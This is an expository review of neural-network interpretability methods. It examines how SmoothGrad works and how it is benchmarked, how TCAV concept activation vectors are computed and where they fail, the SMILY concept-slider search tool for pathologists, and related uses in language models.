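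The rippled function helps explain how similar formulas can rank pixels so differently. Its noisy gradients average 1, their squares average 1.5 and their variance is 0.5. For a second pixel whose score has the same ripple but no upward slope, the gradients would average 0 and their squares 0.5, with the same variance. Classic SmoothGrad therefore measures only the slope, VarGrad measures only the ripple, and the squared version measures both. If the benchmark is right, the fluctuations that the 2017 paper treated as meaningless contain a good deal of information about which pixels matter.

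That conclusion calls for some caution. Hooker and colleagues ranked classic SmoothGrad's pixels with their signs included, so strongly negative pixels came last, whereas the 2017 paper recommended absolute values for photographs. Squaring a single gradient map, which ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, moved it from worse than random to slightly better, a gain much too small to explain the success of squared SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues also averaged 15 noisy copies, fewer than the 50 at which the 2017 pictures stopped visibly improving. Finally, the retrained network differs from the one being explained, so it may learn to use clues that the first one ignored.

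A more serious problem is that the benchmark rewards blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of choosing which pixels to delete without using a network. On a set of bird photographs, deleting 90% of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 61.95% accuracy, whereas deleting a single random rectangle of the same area left it with 5.33%. A large rectangle usually hides the bird, while the pixels that remain after scattered deletion still give a rough view of all of it.

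Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps before running the benchmark. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a map more informative. Yet a standard blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second filter that spreads out bright spots did so in 74. Many of these gains were small. Across the unblurred methods, a measure of blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. A later variant of the benchmark, designed to remove other biases, had the same problem.

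Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. The shape of the deleted area could therefore explain part of the two methods' advantage. Classic SmoothGrad's poor result may likewise reflect scattered deletions as well as an unfaithful map.

### Theories of gradient smoothing

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, challenged the original conjecture mathematically. They expanded SmoothGrad as a Taylor series, which describes a function near a point through its successive rates of change. With one input and many copies, the series is

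SmoothGrad = M + (σ²/2) M″ + (σ⁴/8) M⁗ + …

where M is the plain gradient, M″ is the rate of change of its rate of change, and so on. Since the series contains the plain gradient unchanged, plus higher-order terms, they concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient.

The formula is sound, but the conclusion does not follow. For the rippled function, M is 1 + cos(1000x). With σ = 0.01, the next two terms are −50 cos(1000x) and +1250 cos(1000x). The full series multiplies the cosine by 1 − 50 + 1250 − …, which adds up to e⁻⁵⁰, or practically zero. The higher-order terms cancel the ripple, so they are the smoothing in another form. The series also assumes a function with no corners, but many networks compute functions made of straight pieces. Seo and colleagues answered that neural networks can closely approximate any smooth function, but that does not make a given network smooth.

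Their result for VarGrad is more useful. VarGrad depends only on how the gradient changes near the image, not on the gradient at the image itself, so adding a constant slope to the score would leave the VarGrad map unchanged. This makes VarGrad's success on benchmarks even more puzzling.

In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) proved that SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred network by random sampling, and that the estimate converges as the number of noisy copies grows. They also tried four alternatives to the bell-curve blur, but none was best on every measure.

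This supports the 2017 account of what the averaging does, but it does not show that the discarded fluctuations were meaningless. Zhou and colleagues say that a smoothed gradient may not faithfully represent the original. In their measurements, SmoothGrad did better than plain gradients at locating the object (0.70 against 0.64) but slightly worse on a measure of whether maps reflect what the network has learned (0.032 against 0.028, where lower is better).

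### Gradient smoothing today

PAIR published its code in July 2017, implementing SmoothGrad and a few other methods that SmoothGrad could improve. The current version, described in PAIR's *Saliency Library*, works with any machine learning framework and includes several newer methods. The latest release listed on piwheels' *saliency* page is from March 2024.

By default, the library adds 15% noise, averages 25 copies and turns on a "magnitude" setting. Hooker and colleagues identified the default version of the open-source code as squared SmoothGrad, a variant that is not in the 2017 paper. Someone who cites the paper and runs the code with its default settings may therefore be using a method with very different benchmark results.

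Researchers now mostly treat SmoothGrad as an add-on to other methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, class it as a way to clean up their output. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) analyses the same kind of averaging for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network by fixed rules. It cites a proof that SmoothGrad's sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times the computation.

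In language models, SmoothGrad adds noise to the word embeddings, because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by a small amount. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) combines SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients to estimate which words matter in a comparison of language models with brain activity. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses such estimates to steer a model's answers, found that Integrated Gradients gave more reliable results than SmoothGrad or plain gradients, both for language models and for models that also take images.

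Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the map. For SmoothGrad, that means reporting at least the noise level, the number of noisy copies and the treatment of signs.

The original doubt about the speckle also remains. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to clean up maps of which pixels in a training image influenced a later prediction, but describes it as still uncertain whether the noise being removed encodes real features of the model.

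## Concept directions, from TCAV to a search tool for pathologists

Even a perfectly accurate sensitivity map only marks pixels. A map of a zebra photograph might highlight the animal's flank without showing whether the stripes, the colours or the outline mattered. Each map also covers only one photograph, so anyone who wants to know how a network recognises zebras in general has to look through many maps.

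*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) proposed asking instead about concepts that the user chooses, such as "striped". Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg, Justin Gilmer, Carrie Cai, James Wexler, Fernanda Viégas and Rory Sayres wrote the paper, and they thank Smilkov "for helpful discussions". He became directly involved in 2019, when he and ten others wrote a paper on an image search tool for pathologists that uses the same kind of concept direction.

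### How TCAV works

The user starts with a set of images that show a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images. The user runs both sets through the network and records each image's embedding at one chosen layer, then trains a simple classifier to find a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The network needs no retraining, and "striped" does not have to be one of its labels.

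Testing with CAVs (TCAV) then measures whether moving in that direction would raise a class score. Suppose the layer has two units and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. For one zebra photograph, the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the two units is (2, −1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives

2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = +0.4

so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The program repeats this for many zebra photographs. If the result is positive for 80 out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8.

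The score depends only on the sign of each result, so a photograph with a result of +0.001 counts as much as one with +0.4. A score of 0.8 means that more stripes would help in 80% of the photographs, not that stripes account for 80% of the decision.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a CAV. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train each one many times, typically 500, using a new batch of random images for comparison each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removed a result in which "dotted" had seemed important for zebras. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of CAVs learned from random images, which avoids assuming that chance gives exactly 0.5.

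Many of the results for two standard photograph classifiers were predictable, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others exposed biases in the training data. For example, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor they consulted said she would want to tell the network to put less weight on aneurysms at grade 1. A sensitivity map could have shown her which parts of an image affected the grade, but it would not have named the sign she wanted to correct.

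### The caption experiment

Results that match common sense are fairly weak evidence for a method, so Kim and colleagues also built a test with an approximately known answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and added a one-word caption at the bottom of each. They made four datasets this way and trained one network on each. In one dataset the caption always matched the picture, and in the other three a random word replaced some of the correct captions. Each network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both.

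To find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption, they tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network that had relied on the picture would still do well. All four had relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but what they relied on for cucumbers depended on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores for the "image" and "caption" concepts closely matched these results.

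They then recruited 50 people online to answer the same question using sensitivity maps made with SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. In each of six tasks, participants looked at four photographs with their maps and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network. Participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other did not.

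Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg had helped develop SmoothGrad, which the experiment tested. The experiment is strong evidence that people could not use these maps to answer a simple question, at least for these three classes, but it doesn't settle whether the maps were unfaithful or people misread them. The comparison with TCAV is also a little uneven, because TCAV started with examples of the two candidate concepts and nobody tested whether people given its scores would draw better conclusions. A single number per concept is presumably easier to read than a speckled picture, but it can still mislead if the concept's direction is wrong.

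### Concept sliders for pathologists

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY ("Similar Medical Images Like Yours"), a working prototype that uses CAVs.

A pathologist who is unsure how to grade a prostate biopsy often looks for similar images from past patients whose diagnosis is known. SMILY automates this search by returning the images whose 128-dimensional embeddings are closest to the query's. Its network was trained on general images rather than medical ones.

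The difficulty is that the right kind of similarity depends on the case. A pathologist may care about one small gland while the search matches a large area of inflammation. After several months of design sessions with three pathologists, Cai and colleagues built three ways to steer the search:

- Refine by region. The user crops the image to the part that matters, and the crop becomes the new query.
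- Refine by example. The user picks good results, and the program averages their embeddings and searches from that point, ignoring the original query.
- Refine by concept. The user moves a slider to ask for more or less of a clinical feature, such as fused glands.

The sliders rely on CAVs. Two pathologists marked which features appeared in 100 images, and a simple classifier learned a direction for each feature. About 20 labelled images were enough to get close to the direction learned from all of them. Moving a slider to +0.5 then changes the search as follows:

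new query = old query + 0.5 × CAV

With two dimensions instead of 128, adding half of a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) to a query at (1, 2) gives a new query at (1.3, 2.4). The program returns the images nearest to that point.

SMILY therefore uses CAVs but not TCAV. It has no class score to explain and computes no gradient. Unlike TCAV, it also lets users notice a bad direction, because the search returns visibly wrong images.

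Early users found a fault in the fused-glands slider. They expected that moving it down would return images of separate glands, but it sometimes returned tissue with no glands at all. The original classifier had learned to separate fused glands from random images, so images without glands also counted as the opposite of fused glands. Cai and colleagues retrained the direction using images of the opposing concept, separate glands, as the negative examples.

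### Did the sliders work?

The first study tested whether the tools changed the search results as intended. Pathologists rated how strongly a feature appeared in the results on a seven-point scale, without knowing which results came from a refined search. Across 40 query images and four features, the sliders raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.4. Picking examples raised it from 2.8 to 4.6 on the same images. Refined results contained more of the feature than unrefined ones in 99% of comparisons for the sliders and 82% for the example tool.

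Another pathologist identified most of the features correctly from the slider results without being told their names. For fused glands, however, this pathologist also named three other features, two of which are biologically related to gland fusion.

In a later session, the same slider at its maximum setting returned some images of benign stroma, the connective tissue around glands. Stroma contains small dots that look like extremely fused glands. Cai and colleagues describe such errors as rare, but this one matters because gland fusion helps separate grade 3 prostate cancer from the more serious grade 4. A pathologist exploring that boundary saw harmless tissue presented as an extreme example of a sign of cancer. The error probably occurred because the direction was learned from ordinary examples, and a large step along it reached a part of the space that those examples didn't cover. The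 proposed remedy was to include look-alikes among the negative examples.

In the second study, 12 pathologists each assessed six prostate images, three with SMILY and three with a conventional interface that simply listed the most similar images. All six were difficult cases that pathologists had previously disagreed on.

| Measure (seven-point scale) | SMILY | Conventional |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
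| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust: capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust: benevolence | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". Their diagnostic accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the interfaces. The study compared whole interfaces, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the sliders.

Cai and colleagues describe the result in their abstract as "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", which is a stronger claim than the data can support. Pathologists made only 36 diagnoses with each interface. If they were right about 70% of the time with one interface, a difference of less than roughly 20 percentage points would usually not have been statistically significant. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would require a full clinical trial.

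The rise in trust is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some of it seems deserved, since the pathologists found more useful images and could investigate surprising ones. When the search kept returning a particular abnormality, they could crop out a suspicious area and see whether the results changed, which helped them tell the program's mistakes from their own. But trust rose most in "benevolence", roughly whether the system seems to be on the user's side, and a responsive interface can give that impression whether or not it improves a diagnosis.

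Control over the search can also make it easier to find support for a mistaken hunch. Some pathologists became more confident in a diagnosis as they refined the search and found more matching cases. One worried about "putting in my subjective interpretation hoping to get that response back". Cai and colleagues found no sign of worse decisions but warned about confirmation bias. Greater trust in the tool is good only if people also learn when not to trust it, but they measured trust only once, after all the cases, so they could not see whether it fell when the results were misleading.

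### Problems with concept directions

The fused-glands error is an example of entanglement, in which a direction learned for one concept also contains another. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, so that they knew the right answer. In one version, only triangles could be red. They trained a network to detect striped triangles and ran TCAV on it. "Red" got a high score, although the network was probably not using red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, whatever their colour.

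TCAV makes this worse because it counts how many results are positive and ignores their size. Suppose a class score depends only on how triangular a shape is, with gradient (1, 0). A pure "red" direction of (0, 1) would give zero. If many of the red examples are triangles, the learned direction might tilt slightly, to about (0.1, 0.995). The result is then +0.1 for every image, and red gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

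A concept's apparent effect can also change with the layer tested. In the same synthetic pictures, Nicolson and colleagues found one case where the concept "cross" seemed to count in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next. Results from different layers disagreed completely in 5.5% of the synthetic tests and 2.1% of those on a standard photograph classifier, and substantially in 23% and 14%. A direction can also depend on position, so that it represents stripes on the left of an image rather than stripes in general.

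Their test on skin cancer images is closer to SMILY's use. When they trained CAVs for medical features against random images, the classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate, where 50% is chance. Replacing the random images with ones that experts had marked as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60% to 75%. CAVs for irrelevant features, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80% to 90%. A simple direction may therefore capture the features that matter most to doctors less well than irrelevant ones.

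The examples are also a security weakness. Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that subtle changes to the examples can reverse TCAV's result.

Even with honest, well-chosen examples, TCAV scores vary with the random images drawn. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. However, the variance of the TCAV score often stops shrinking, because some photographs have results so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV's direction flips their sign.

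Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging many runs, each with a modest number of random images, to get a stable score. To get a stable direction, which a slider needs, they recommend using as many random images as possible. For directions, they also suggest replacing the classifier with the difference between the average embedding of the concept images and that of the random ones. This is the same arithmetic as the Embedding Projector's custom axis, although they trace its use for CAVs to a 2019 dissertation. It is about 46 times faster than the usual classifier, according to a study they cite.

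More random images cannot fix a bad choice of concept examples, and a very stable direction may still be entangled. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless argue against abandoning CAVs. They recommend testing several layers, checking whether related concepts have similar directions, and mapping which parts of the image a direction depends on. Some of the faults can be useful. For example, separate directions for stripes on the left and on the right can reveal whether a network is sensitive to position. This seems a reasonable defence of using CAVs to explore a network, but a high TCAV score alone is not good evidence that the network uses the named concept.

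### Concept directions in language models

Researchers have also applied TCAV to text. *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for the interpretability software library Captum, defines a "Positive Adjectives" concept with words such as "good" and "lovely" and contrasts it with neutral examples. Wenkmann and Garreau tested CAVs on a small language model, SmolLM2, and found that the directions became more stable as the number of random examples grew, at about the same rate as in image networks.

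They also describe steering as a use of CAVs. Steering adds or subtracts a concept direction in a language model's internal activations to change traits such as honesty or sentiment in the output. SMILY's sliders use the same arithmetic but change only the search query, while steering changes the computation that produces the answer.

The similarity does not show that steering came from TCAV, still less from SMILY. Cai and colleagues cite 2013 work on word embeddings, where the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that used simple classifiers to find meaningful directions inside networks. Later researchers could have taken the idea from any of these. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining language models, also scores how much concepts contribute to an output. It attaches human-readable labels to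 the concepts in a separate step, whereas a TCAV user starts with a named concept.

The documentation for Lilac, Smilkov's later company, describes a "conceptual search" in which users teach the program a concept with positive and negative examples, then search a collection of text for it. Like SMILY, it searches using embeddings. SMILY probably influenced Lilac, since Smilkov was involved in both, but Lilac's documentation mentions neither CAVs nor TCAV.

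Lilac's users face the same problem of choosing examples. The code sample in its documentation defines "spam" with two strings of random characters as positive examples and one ordinary sentence as the negative example. The sample is only meant to show the commands, but a concept learned from those three examples would probably match gibberish and miss a well-written advertisement.
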